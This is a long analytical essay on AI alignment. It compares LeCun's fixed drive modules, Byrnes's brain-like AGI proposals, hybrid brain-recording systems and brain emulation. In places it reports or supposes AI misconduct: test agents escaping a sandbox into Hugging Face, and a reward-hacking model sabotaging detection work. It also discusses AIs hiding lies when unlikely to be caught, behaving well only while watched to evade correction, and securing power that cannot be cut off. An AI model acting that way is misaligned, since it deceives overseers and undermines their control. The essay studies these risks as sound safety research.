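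LeCun wrote that the intrinsic cost must be "immutable and not subject to learning", to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. An auditor could then be confident that the module running today is the one they approved. He also ruled out external modification, which, taken literally, would stop engineers from correcting a mistake such as the robot's preference for its battery. But he presumably wanted to prevent tampering, and engineers could still release a new version. Elsewhere, he let a separate module, the configurator, modulate the intrinsic cost so that the agent behaves differently at different times. This creates more work for auditors, because someone who had read only the intrinsic cost would not know how strongly each drive counted at a given moment.

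LeCun still regards this kind of design as the route to safe AI. In a Paris talk while at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", in contrast to language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), his slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, presents the 2022 architecture as a long-term vision and adds *guardrail objectives*, which are extra costs that apply at every step of a plan alongside the task cost. In October he told an audience in Seoul that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risks from AI agents, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026).

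In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes LeCun as saying, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents. Better sandboxes would very likely have prevented the break-in. But nobody had asked the agents to break in, and the independent evaluator METR concluded in August 2026 that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Engineers can contain a system without knowing its aims. The incident is weak evidence about LeCun's own architecture, because those agents were language models with no separate cost module. But he still needs an argument that the module would produce good aims.

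Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that LeCun hasn't specified the drives in his intrinsic cost module. LeCun's 2022 paper lists possible drives in a few sentences, including hunger, curiosity and pleasure at human joy, but gives no code for them. Byrnes thinks some of these drives would work against human control. An agent that dislikes a low battery, for example, has a reason to secure a power supply that no one can cut off. He sees the intrinsic cost as another reward function that no one yet knows how to write. Guardrails might help, but LeCun doesn't explain in the slides how to write one for a requirement as vague as not manipulating people. Both men think people should write the module, but Byrnes argues that reading it is only useful if someone can tell whether its contents are good.

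### One reward, two learned goals

Even a correct rule determines only what a system is rewarded for. The goals the system learns also depend on the situations in which it earned the reward.

Suppose the hospital robot trains on day shifts, when a nurse always walks to the rooms where patients are calling. One copy of the robot learns to answer calls, and another learns to follow the nurse. In the state with gaps of 2, 3 and 6, both copies end up in the right rooms, finish with gaps of 4, 3 and 0, and earn a reward of 2. Their rewards could stay identical through a year of training.

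Then the robots start working nights. Six patients call while the nurse is walking to the kitchen. The first copy answers the calls and gets a reward of 2. The second follows the nurse, uses the same amount of battery and leaves all six patients waiting. Its gaps are now 4, 3 and 6, so D rises from 7 to 7.81 and its reward is −0.81. The drive module gave the correct score every time, but even an auditor who understood the module perfectly could not have told the two robots apart before the night shift.

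A robot that plans ahead could avoid this mistake by predicting six unanswered calls, scoring that prediction with the rule, and staying away from the kitchen. This is a good reason to apply the drives directly to predicted outcomes, as a hybrid could. But the prediction comes from a learned model, which may have learned that calls stop wherever the nurse goes. The robot can also plan only so many steps ahead, and beyond those it has to rely on a learned estimator such as LeCun's critic. If rewards arrive at a steady rate and the agent discounts them by γ = 0.99 per step, the first ten steps account for 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of the total value. A robot that plans ten steps ahead would therefore use the readable rule for only about a tenth of the value it assigns to a plan, and the opaque critic would supply the rest.

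Two experiments published in 2022 showed that an agent can learn a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game called CoinRun, rewarding them for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it learned to do by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, despite the penalties.

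These were small agents in simple worlds, and better training can reduce the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common when they placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels. So an audit should cover the training situations as well as the reward code. For the hospital robot, someone would need to list everything that was always present when a call was answered, notice that a nurse was on the list, and add some training shifts without a nurse. But auditors will only find the coincidences they think to look for, and a system with a rich model of the world can learn to rely on many.

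*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic, found a similar gap between rewards and values in a much more capable system. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. They rewarded the model when its code passed a set of tests that people could read. The model learned to cheat, which is called *reward hacking*, using tricks such as ending the program early in a way that the testing software counted as success. It also began to misbehave outside these tasks. When asked to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

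The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward code was the same in both cases, and the rewarded behaviour was mostly the same. Because the instruction was outside the reward code, an auditor who examined only that code would have reached the same conclusions about both models.

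### Sugar is easier to score than welfare

The robot's drives were easy to write because each one reads a meter. Some biological drives work similarly. For example, a brainstem circuit can respond to sugar because nerves from the tongue deliver a taste signal directly to it. But no nerve or sensor detects whether something is good for people. If a machine has that information at all, it is somewhere in the learned model of the world, so engineers face the problem that Byrnes's Thought Assessors are supposed to solve in the brain. The units that carry the information may also differ each time engineers train the system.

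LeCun's guardrails face this difficulty. In his diagrams, they score the world model's predicted state, an abstract representation that the model has learned. His planner also works at several levels, each with its own guardrails. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level deals with getting to the airport and a lower level with finding a taxi. Engineers would therefore have to express a safety rule in several learned representations.

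Further learning can also change what a drive does without changing its code. Suppose that at the time of the audit, unit 412 becomes active when a person nearby is in distress, and the engineers write a drive that penalises activity in that unit. Six months later, after more learning, the unit responds mainly to loud noise, so the drive makes the robot avoid noisy things such as vacuum cleaners. A second auditor who compares the code with the approved version will find no difference.

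The obvious remedy is a translator, a second network that takes in sensor data or the world model's activity and outputs a number for something people care about. In one version that Byrnes works through, people rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is feeling joy, is in pain or is praising the machine. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost. The network is then hard-wired in LeCun's sense, because nothing the agent learns can alter it, but it is also another large neural network that nobody can interpret.

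Byrnes describes two ways such a translator could go wrong. A machine might strap people into beds and keep them on a heroin drip, delirious and endlessly thankful, because that scene could get very high scores for joy, company and praise. Or it might find that certain odd textures in a video raise the score for no good reason, and spend its time making such videos. The heroin case is partly a fault in the questions, since none of them asks whether people are free to leave. The texture case comes from an error in the network, which more questions wouldn't fix.

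Ordinary testing may miss such errors because a planner searches for high scores. Suppose a translator badly overrates one plan in every 10,000. An auditor who tests it on 1,000 randomly chosen plans has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding nothing wrong. A planner that considers 100,000 plans will come across about ten overrated ones. If they score higher than every accurately rated plan, the planner is almost certain to choose one of them. A reassuring audit would need to search for the translator's mistakes at least as hard as the system does, which will be difficult if the system is cleverer than the auditors.

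Engineers can keep every drive readable by limiting the drives to meters and sensors, but such drives leave out most of what people care about. If engineers instead connect drives to concepts such as distress and consent, much of the meaning depends on a translator. The written drive "reduce human distress" would look good to an auditor, but whether the system acts that way depends on what the translator counts as distress.

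A hybrid may have a modest advantage here. If its cortical predictor supplied a human prior, a translator would have less to learn, and its errors might be more familiar. Researchers would have to test this.

### Which design would be easier to inspect?

Readable drives alone don't favour the hybrid, because programmers can just as easily read the code in the reward function slot that *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes. LeCun's proposal for explicit, unchangeable drives, the best-known of its kind, belongs mostly on the from-scratch side because his world models learn from video and other sensor data, without brain recordings.

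Keramati and Gutkin also tested their formula on simulated agents that began with no knowledge. An agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at a time. Over a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. When they ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 trials each, the farthest any agent strayed was 61 units. Every agent had the same readable drive, and an auditor could have seen from the formula alone that moving away from the set point is punishing. But Keramati and Gutkin had to run the simulations to find out how far an untrained agent might stray before it learned this.

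The hybrid has some advantage when engineers want to change a drive, because the old drive did not shape its predictor. In a from-scratch system, the old reward function influenced what the system explored and therefore what it knows. But in either design, any critic trained on the old drives would need retraining, and until then the system would partly follow those drives.

From-scratch designs have their own advantage, a complete training history. Engineers can store everything the system ever saw, search it for coincidences like the ever-present nurse, and rerun the training with the coincidence removed. The learned part of a hybrid reflects decades of its volunteers' lives, and nobody has a log of those decades or can rerun them with one event removed. If the hybrid behaves strangely around dogs, the cause may be a frightening encounter that even the volunteer has forgotten.

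A predictor derived from human brains would have some features that could make it easier to understand than other networks. Its outputs correspond to places in the cortex that neuroscientists have studied for decades, and researchers could ask the volunteers what they were thinking when a particular pattern appeared. But the cortical labels apply only to the outputs, and any concepts would be in earlier layers. In TRIBE v2, much of what precedes the final layers is an ordinary language model, so auditing it would largely mean auditing a language model.

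The 2026 memo on brain emulation goes further and questions whether a human copy would be more trustworthy than an AI. It argues that developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have put much more effort into designing and testing language models. Researchers could record every simulated neuron in a digital emulation, which no one can do in a living person. But they would still have to interpret billions of neurons, with far less practice than they have had on language models.

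Some evidence suggests that this practice helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to do whatever it believed the models that score AI answers would rate highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. The exercise tested only one aim in one model, and that aim left traces in the training data.

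The memo's argument is less decisive than it sounds for choosing between the two brain-like designs. A cortical predictor is an ordinary neural network, so many of the tools built for language models should work on it with some adaptation. A from-scratch AGI would also be unfamiliar, and it would have formed its concepts without human brain data. Byrnes expects any brain-like AGI to keep learning during use, so inspectors would have to audit it repeatedly. A hybrid's makers could freeze the predictor and inspect it thoroughly once, but then the system couldn't learn anything new. If they let it keep learning, their audit would also go out of date.

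Researchers could use the same kind of exercise to compare the two designs. They would build small versions of each, give some of them a hidden aim that the drive code doesn't reveal, and give audit teams equal time and access. If the teams found the aim more often in the hybrids, that would be much better evidence for the hybrid than the readability of its drives, since the drives in a from-scratch system can be just as readable.

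## Can a brain-like system built from scratch be given good motives?

Readable drives are useful only if someone knows which drives to write. Working that out is most of the problem for a system built from scratch, because all its motives must develop from its reward function and experience.

### The case for starting from nothing

On Byrnes's theory, human minds already develop this way. A newborn's cortex contains no recordings of anyone else's brain, and the instructions for its innate drives fit in a genome, yet many babies grow into kind adults. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says that human social instincts seem to prove that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless.

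Engineers building a brain-like system from scratch could also leave out spite, rage and the desire for status, which evolved in humans. Engineers building a hybrid could leave spite out of its drive modules too, but the learned part would still come from recordings of people who had felt spite for decades, and it might contain their grudges.

Engineers who build a brain-like system from scratch could repeat its childhood under different conditions. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, a post revised in January 2026, Byrnes estimates that computer chips operate about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running its algorithms in parallel, a system could learn 1,000 times faster than a person and get through 20 years of experience in about a week. He warns that the real speed could be much lower or higher. At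 roughly that speed, engineers could run an experiment that nobody could run on children, raising one system with a sympathy drive and another without it, in the same simulated world and from the same starting parameters, to see what difference the drive made.

A from-scratch design also wouldn't copy anyone's mind, so no volunteer's private attitudes would end up in a product. It would still raise ethical worries, since Byrnes expects any brain-like AGI to be conscious, even if its designers try to prevent it.

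The newborn is a less convincing precedent if the cortex is already partly trained at birth. Byrnes thinks it starts untrained, but acknowledges in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably disagree. If they are right, a baby begins with more than drives and a learning algorithm, and engineers would have to work out those additional features too. Babies also have human bodies and grow up among people, and some still become cruel.

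### If the cortex comes first

Much depends on which parts of the brain researchers reverse-engineer first. Byrnes has warned that if they understand the neocortex before the hypothalamus and brainstem, they will know how to build an AGI with "radically alien motivations" but not how to give it anything like human empathy.

Byrnes reasons that a learning algorithm will work with almost any reward function. If programmers gave AlphaZero +1 for losing and −1 for winning, it would practise until it was superb at losing. If they gave its successor MuZero a reward of 0 for everything, it would make random moves forever. He argues that neither program would develop a concern for justice.

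Researchers also study how to maximise reward far more than what the reward should be. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says that a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends only a few paragraphs on the choice of reward. He finds the same imbalance in neuroscience that borrows from AI. Flourish's search for the cortex's core algorithm is another example.

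In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes plans for a future in which the warning has come true. In this scenario, one group has worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and has built an AGI that lies and cheats for reward. Other groups are at most a year or two behind, and perhaps only months. The freedom to choose every drive then looks less attractive, because careless groups would have it too. Byrnes also expects competition to favour selfish, ruthless systems over generous ones.

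Alien motives aren't necessarily dangerous, however. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble a person's, as long as they lead it to behave safely in the situations it actually encounters where it could do serious harm. That is an easier standard to meet than human-like compassion. But the essay concedes that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motives happen not to rule out.

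### Designing motives for a purpose

Byrnes describes two routes to good motives. In the one he calls *controlled AGI*, the designers start with a specific goal for the system, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, or doing whatever the user asks. They look for a reward function and a training environment that would give the system that goal. They may also use interpretability tools, which examine the inside of a trained model, to check which goals it has learned. Their confidence in the system comes from knowing its goals.

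The difficulty begins with the reward function, because code can only respond to what it detects. Byrnes's example is a penalty for lying. Punishing lies sounds like a good idea and punishing the system for getting caught sounds like a bad one, but they are the same rule, since the penalty applies only when someone catches the lie. Suppose a lie gains the system g, someone catches it with probability q, and the penalty is p. On average, lying earns

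g − qp

If a lie gains 2 and being caught brings a penalty of 10, a lie that people catch half the time earns −3 on average, so the system learns to be honest in those cases. A lie they catch one time in ten earns +1 on average. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the break-even point from a 20% chance of being caught to 2%, but it also makes skill at hiding lies more valuable.

Vague aims are even harder to give a system. Byrnes has some ideas for giving it simple goals that are concrete, easy to measure or closely related to people's feelings, but he doesn't know how to make it pursue something like "what people would want if they knew more". As he notes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), engineers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. There is also no example of a controlled AGI in nature, and he thinks building one might be impossible.

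### The dispute over the "Era of Experience"

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, sketched a plan of this kind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on things computers can measure, such as profit, exam results or energy use. A neural network would select and combine these signals to suit each request. If a user wanted to get fitter, it might combine their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The system would then adjust the combination based on the user's satisfaction, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

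Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). A system rewarded for steps, he points out, could take the user's fitness tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise on pain of death. Adjusting the combination doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the reward is

R = w₁ × (thousands of steps) + w₂ × (hours of sleep)

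Encouraging the user produces 8,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep, while the paint shaker produces 40,000 steps and the same sleep. The shaker therefore earns more reward for every positive value of w₁, and if w₁ is 0, the system has no reason to encourage walking. If the engineers cap the count at 10,000 steps, the shaker still earns more, and the system runs it for less time. Byrnes imagines a reward built from a hundred such signals and calls the range of possible combinations a "100-dimensional snake pit", because he thinks every one of them would lead to dangerous behaviour.

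Silver had already offered a partial answer in a podcast. He said that an AI whose overall goal was human well-being would notice if its paperclip factories were causing distress and would change course. He didn't claim to have a complete solution and said that an enormous amount of research remained. Byrnes objects that an AI rewarded for fewer signs of distress could also interfere with the people or the signs.

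Silver's view seems reasonable for today's agents. Engineers train an agent and watch what it does, so they would notice a problem like the paint shaker. If the agent misbehaves, they switch it off, change something and try again. Byrnes agrees that this works now, but expects it to fail once a system can predict the correction and plan around it, for example by behaving well while people are watching. If he is right, the ability to repeat training is an advantage only while the systems are too weak to deceive the engineers.

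One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers might have to learn to prevent this sort of cheating before they could build such capable agents, in which case the solution would come in time. No one has tested either prediction on a system that could plan that well. Part of the disagreement is about details that Silver and Sutton left out. They described their plan in a few paragraphs, and Byrnes says his account of how the feedback would work is a guess.

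### Borrowing human social drives

Byrnes is more hopeful about the route he calls *social-instinct AGI*. Researchers would first work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem give rise to social and moral feelings. They would then leave out the drives they disliked, write the rest as a reward function, and give the system suitable experience. The designers wouldn't know exactly what goals the system would develop, but they would trust it because they understood the process that produced those goals and because similar drives sometimes make people kind.

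A brain-like AGI built from scratch can be partly modelled on humans without using any brain recordings. A social-instinct AGI has drives modelled on human ones but learns its own concepts, which makes it roughly the reverse of a hybrid.

Byrnes's 2026 notes concentrate on four social drives.

| Drive | What feels rewarding | Byrnes's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend feels good | Keep |
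| Approval Reward | A friend feels good while thinking about me | Keep |
| Schadenfreude Reward | An enemy feels bad | Leave out |
| Provocation Reward | An enemy feels bad while thinking about me | Leave out |

The hostile drives are the friendly ones with the sign reversed. In a much simplified form, the reward is r = s × f, where f is how good the other person feels and s is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Leaving out the hostile drives means replacing every negative s with 0. The system would then get no pleasure from an enemy's pain, but it would have no sympathy for the enemy either, so how it treats people would depend heavily on whom it regards as a friend.

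Byrnes thinks the brain circuits for compassion and schadenfreude are separate enough for engineers to turn one up and the other off. But he expects side effects and describes the situation as "a bit of a mess". Some other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

Even the two friendly drives can go wrong. Sympathy Reward alone would favour maximum pleasure, whether or not people wanted to live that way. In humans, Approval Reward counteracts this by making people proud of being honest and of respecting what others want. Byrnes worries about how the combination would work in a very powerful system:

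- The system might care about too few beings or too many. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
- Its honesty might depend on the possibility of getting caught.
- Its long-term goals might gradually overwhelm its pride in behaving well.

The formula for lying helps with the last two. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. If conscience is only this, it is just the term qp, which falls to zero for a system clever enough never to be caught. But people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. This kind of pride subtracts a further amount k whether or not the lie is discovered, so the net gain from lying is g − qp − k. If k is 3 and q is 0, a lie that gains 2 isn't worth telling, but a lie that gains 5 is.

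Byrnes argues both sides through an imaginary pessimist and optimist. The pessimist says that pride needs occasional exposure to real disapproval and that unchecked power corrupts people. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Opponents whom Lee's government detained might dispute this, and one politician would be weak evidence anyway. The optimist also hopes that engineers could find whatever makes human pride depend on outside approval and change it.

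People's experience of one another would be a poor guide to such a system. Researchers may understand only 20% of the relevant circuitry, perhaps enough to reproduce 80% of human social behaviour. The system will probably not grow up with a human body, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain could hold. Its designers would therefore need a detailed theory of how innate drives and experience combine to produce morality. Byrnes describes this theory as a "yet-to-be-written" textbook. For now, his favourite plan is to build an argumentative, nerdy AGI that enjoys finding out the truth about the dangers of advanced AI and telling people about it. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail," but the other plans he can think of seem worse.

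### Agents that share a partner's distress

Small experiments have tested designed social drives. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained pairs of artificial agents that each had to keep their own internal state healthy. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In the other, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own. Across three simple environments, the agents helped each other only when their states were coupled. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) reported the same pattern.

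Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula shows why observation is not enough. In a made-up case, an agent is 1 unit short of food and its partner is 5 short. Sharing would leave each of them 2 short. Let c be the strength of the coupling, and let the agent's total discomfort be

D = √(own gap² + (c × partner's gap)²)

Without coupling (c = 0), sharing raises D from 1 to 2 and earns a reward of −1, no matter how clearly the agent can see that its partner is starving. With c = 1, sharing lowers D from 5.10 to 2.83 and earns a reward of 2.27. The agent benefits from sharing when c is above about 0.38.

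Unsurprisingly, agents help when a partner's suffering counts as their own. The observation result is more useful because it shows, in working agents, that knowing about another's needs doesn't by itself produce concern. A designed drive can supply that concern in a system that has never seen human data. But the environments were simple, and a partner's hunger is much easier to define than a person's welfare.

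Yoshida and Man also removed the agents' direct access to a partner's state. The agents learned to infer it from the partner's outward displays of emotion by working backwards from how their own states produced such displays. This works if the two agents have similar bodies. An AGI without a human body would find it harder to infer that a patient who jokes before an operation is frightened.

Coupling could also encourage avoidance. A person can turn away from a beggar to escape an unpleasant feeling, and Byrnes argues that people's drives affect whom they empathise with and whom they shut out. An agent that feels another's distress only when it pays attention could learn to stop paying attention. Byrnes would therefore make paying attention to people rewarding.

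### What artificial data leaves out

A system that learns only in simulations gets no natural examples of how people keep promises, refuse politely or forgive one another. Engineers can program simulated people to follow norms, but only norms they know well enough to write down, and many of the norms people live by have never been written down.

Simulated people may also be simpler than real ones. A care robot might train in a simulated hospital where every patient in pain calls for help, and learn that quiet patients are comfortable. Suppose a real hospital has 100 patients, 50 of them in pain, and 20 of those keep quiet because they don't want to be a nuisance. With the 50 comfortable patients, that makes 70 quiet patients, 29% of whom are in pain. Even with a good sympathy drive, the robot would fail to help those 20 because it would take them to be comfortable.

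The robot could correct its mistake if it kept learning, but then its engineers would lose control of the training data. Byrnes argues in the new part of *Two paths forward* that programmers can choose an AGI's "childhood environment", but it will eventually learn from the real world. He compares the programmers to parents whose grown-up children move to a distant city and adopt whatever habits suit them there. As a first approximation, he suggests ignoring the childhood and asking what the reward function will lead to after years in the real world.

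He then qualifies this, because people raised in different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life. An AGI might also take irreversible actions soon after its release, or edit itself so that its childhood desires became permanent. A system raised among simulated people who vanished at the end of each session could carry odd ideas about people into the real world.

Artificial data is a particular problem for social-instinct AGI, which needs concepts of human emotions, a habit of attending to people, and situations in which people's feelings trigger its drives. Byrnes would provide these through human video, detectors for faces and voices, and live conversation. The friendliest version of the from-scratch design therefore doesn't learn from artificial data alone.

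### Adding human data later

Engineers can add human data, such as films, books or conversations, once the drives are in place. The system still counts as built from scratch as long as it uses no brain recordings. Jilk and colleagues proposed in 2017 that engineers install human-like social instincts in an AGI and then raise it in a loving family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but doubts it is practical or necessary.

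Byrnes's main concern is time. If a system could get through a 20-year childhood in a week, 5,000 hours of live conversation would add about 30 weeks. Ten copies talking to ten people at once could cut that to three weeks, if engineers could merge what the copies learned. Video would take less time because the system can watch it at high speed. Engineers could also label which people in the videos the system should admire. Byrnes doesn't know whether this would work, and he would still keep some live contact, since people in a video can't approve or disapprove of the viewer.

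It matters whether a system has social drives before it learns about human norms. In Byrnes's example, someone sees a man called Ahmed queueing for ice cream. An observer without social drives learns that queueing is one way to get ice cream. Most people also feel a slight pull to queue themselves, especially if they like Ahmed. On this view, a system with no social drives could watch every film ever made and learn only how norms work, including when it could safely break them. With something like Approval Reward in place, it could also learn from the same films to care about following those norms.

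Adding human data to the from-scratch system would bring the two designs closer together. It could get a human prior from video and text, so the hybrid's only remaining advantage would be whatever brain recordings add beyond those sources, which experiments have barely begun to measure. The from-scratch system would also lose some of its advantages, because films show plenty of lying and bullying and no team could check every hour of them. But engineers could still remove a bad source and retrain, and the system would already have its drives when it first saw a human face.

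## Is a mixture of human and artificial parts safer or riskier than either alone?

A from-scratch system that learns from films and a hybrid with designed drives both mix human material with artificial parts. The hybrid mixes them more thoroughly. Some writers on AI safety think a partial copy of a brain could be more dangerous than either a faithful copy of a person or a fully engineered machine.

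Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version of this worry. Bostrom compares whole brain emulation with synthetic AI, which doesn't copy the brain, and with *neuromorphic AI*, which imitates some of the cortex's organisation but not faithfully enough to be an emulation. He thinks neuromorphic designs are less safe than synthetic ones on average, because "imitation can substitute for understanding". People who build a system from the ground up usually have to know how it works, but people who copy pieces of a brain can end up with a working machine that they don't understand. An emulation has the same drawback, but a good enough one would at least have human motives, which a neuromorphic AI would not have by default.

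In a note, Bostrom suggests that a system counts as an emulation if it reproduces human values, or the full range of human thinking and evaluating. Neither design meets this test, because the hybrid's engineers deliberately replace the drives and the from-scratch design copies only the brain's learning methods. Under Bostrom's argument, then, the two differ mainly in how much their builders would understand. Engineers who write a brain-like learning algorithm have to understand the algorithm, if not what it learns, while those who fit a cortical predictor to recordings can succeed without understanding either.

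Participants in a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, also advised against promoting emulation. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser's report on the workshop, quoted in the online discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, gives the best guess that "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech" (whole brain emulation). The deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superhuman machines sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. Unlike Bostrom's worry, this one doesn't depend on how a finished neuromorphic system would behave.

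*Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI* (Salamon, 2011) reports that most workshop participants at the 2009 summit had said in an informal poll that emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. The two groups did not necessarily disagree, since a finished emulation could be safe even if trying to build one is dangerous.

With hybrids too, the safety of the finished system depends on what it would want and do, while the safety of the research towards it depends on what other people could do with the results. For example, a hybrid might treat patients well in its makers' hospital while a rival company connects the published cortical predictor to a drive for profit. Another might treat patients badly but contain nothing that would help anyone build a more powerful AI.

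### Filling the gaps with machine learning

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, makes the fullest recent argument against partial copies. Its author, who disclaims expertise in neuroscience, thinks a true emulation would be worth its risks because it would have roughly human values. The author's concern is *partial brain emulations*, which reproduce something that makes brains powerful without reproducing a whole person. The author guesses that solving between 5% and 95% of the emulation problem would be quite bad.

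The post is about research, but much of its reasoning also applies to a finished hybrid. Nobody can measure every part of a brain, so a team might not know, for example, how a certain kind of neuron changes over several hours. It can train a network to supply the missing behaviour and keep whatever makes the whole system work, but many rules might work without matching the human one. If 1,000 rules would make the system competent and ten of those would also make it learn as people do, training that checks only for competence has about a 1% chance of finding one of the ten, assuming it is equally likely to find any of the 1,000. The team could also train the system to imitate people, but the author argues that language models show how much easier it is to imitate people fairly well than to reproduce the mechanism that makes people generalise as they do.

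A hybrid would have many such gaps. TRIBE v2 already gets its concepts of language from a model trained on text. A hybrid built on something similar would also need a way to predict the results of its actions, and probably a translator to connect its drives to concepts. Engineers would train all of these parts with ordinary machine learning, but they would write the drives themselves by hand, so people could at least read those.

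*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work* (2023) discusses a plan by the AI safety researcher known as Davidad to scan and emulate human brains, perhaps before 2040. One participant asked whether a team could instead train a giant network to predict neural activity, as a language model predicts words. Such a network would be very like a cortical predictor. Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, feared it would be powerful but not necessarily aligned. It might match a brain's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in new situations.

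Another participant thought neural activity would be slightly better training material than words because it contains more information about the process that produces the words, but still saw a serious risk of failure outside the training data. A detailed enough scan of a brain's physical structure would let researchers deduce what the brain would do next, while recordings only let them extrapolate from what it has done before.

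A third speaker was more hopeful about emulations, arguing that the simplest way to fake many human responses may be to work as a human does. That seems plausible for a system that has to match a brain in great detail, but less so for a cortical predictor, because there may be much simpler ways to match a blurred fMRI signal.

### How long would the likeness last?

Davidad's plan depends on how much of a brain a copy has to include. He gives a standard argument that much of the brain's chemistry can be left out. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster, and in that time chemicals can't diffuse much farther than the tiny gap at a synapse, where one neuron signals to another. The information processing behind thought must therefore happen at synapses or through electrical changes across cell membranes. Even if this argument is right, a copy would need more than a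 wiring diagram. Davidad estimated about a 70% chance that proteins in neurons' membranes would be a serious obstacle, and about a 30% chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be.

Commenters on the dialogue objected that most of what matters in human thought takes longer than a quick reaction. One said that thoughts longer than five minutes may require lasting changes at synapses. Another noted that the worm *C. elegans* stores some of what it learns in protein circuits inside its neurons, which can take hours to change. So how accurate a copy must be may depend on how long it has to run. A model could correctly predict someone's next remark and still be wrong about what they would conclude after an afternoon's thought. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says there is no scientific consensus on what a "good enough" emulation is.

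The 2026 post describes a near-copy that matches a person for 30 seconds and then slowly becomes more alien as its artificial learning rules take effect. In the comments, the author adds that the errors would probably be missing or distorted processes rather than random noise, so the copy might fail to form certain concepts or to dread things it ought to dread.

A small consistent bias can eventually outgrow larger random errors, because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose each minute of thought adds a random error with a typical size of 1 and a constant bias of 0.1. After n minutes, the random errors usually total around √n, while the bias totals 0.1n. Both come to about 10 after 100 minutes. After 10,000 minutes, or about a week, the random errors total about 100 and the bias totals 1,000.

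A hybrid that keeps learning could drift even if its predictor were perfect on the first day, because its new drives would score all its new experience. In the hospital example, a hybrid might have learned from its volunteers' recordings that some quiet patients are in pain, unlike a robot trained in a simple simulation. Suppose it initially estimates that 30% of quiet patients are in pain, and gives that estimate as much weight as if it had already met 200 of them.

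Its drive module, however, detects pain only through call lights. Every quiet patient therefore counts as comfortable, and after n more of them the robot's estimate is

p = (0.3 × 200) / (200 + n)

Suppose the ward has 70 quiet patients a day, and the robot checks on them only while p is above 10%.

| End of day | Estimated share in pain | Does it check on quiet patients? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Yes |
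| 1 | 22% | Yes |
| 3 | 15% | Yes |
| 6 | 9.7% | No |
| 30 | 2.6% | No |

The robot has lost an accurate human belief in less than a week, although the drive code is unchanged and the robot still scores patients' pain as bad.

If the engineers gave the belief as much weight as evidence from 20,000 patients, the robot would keep checking for about 19 months. But it would be just as slow to learn that quiet patients on another ward were comfortable. A better fix would be for nurses to ask quiet patients how they feel and enter the answers into the drive module. The evidence would then support the inherited belief. Human priors are likely to last only where the new drives respond to the facts that made those priors useful to people.

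### Ability before decency

The post's author also doubts that intelligence and goodness are so closely linked that a copy lacking either one would be useless. Research could stall after producing a machine that is capable but lacks whatever makes people decent.

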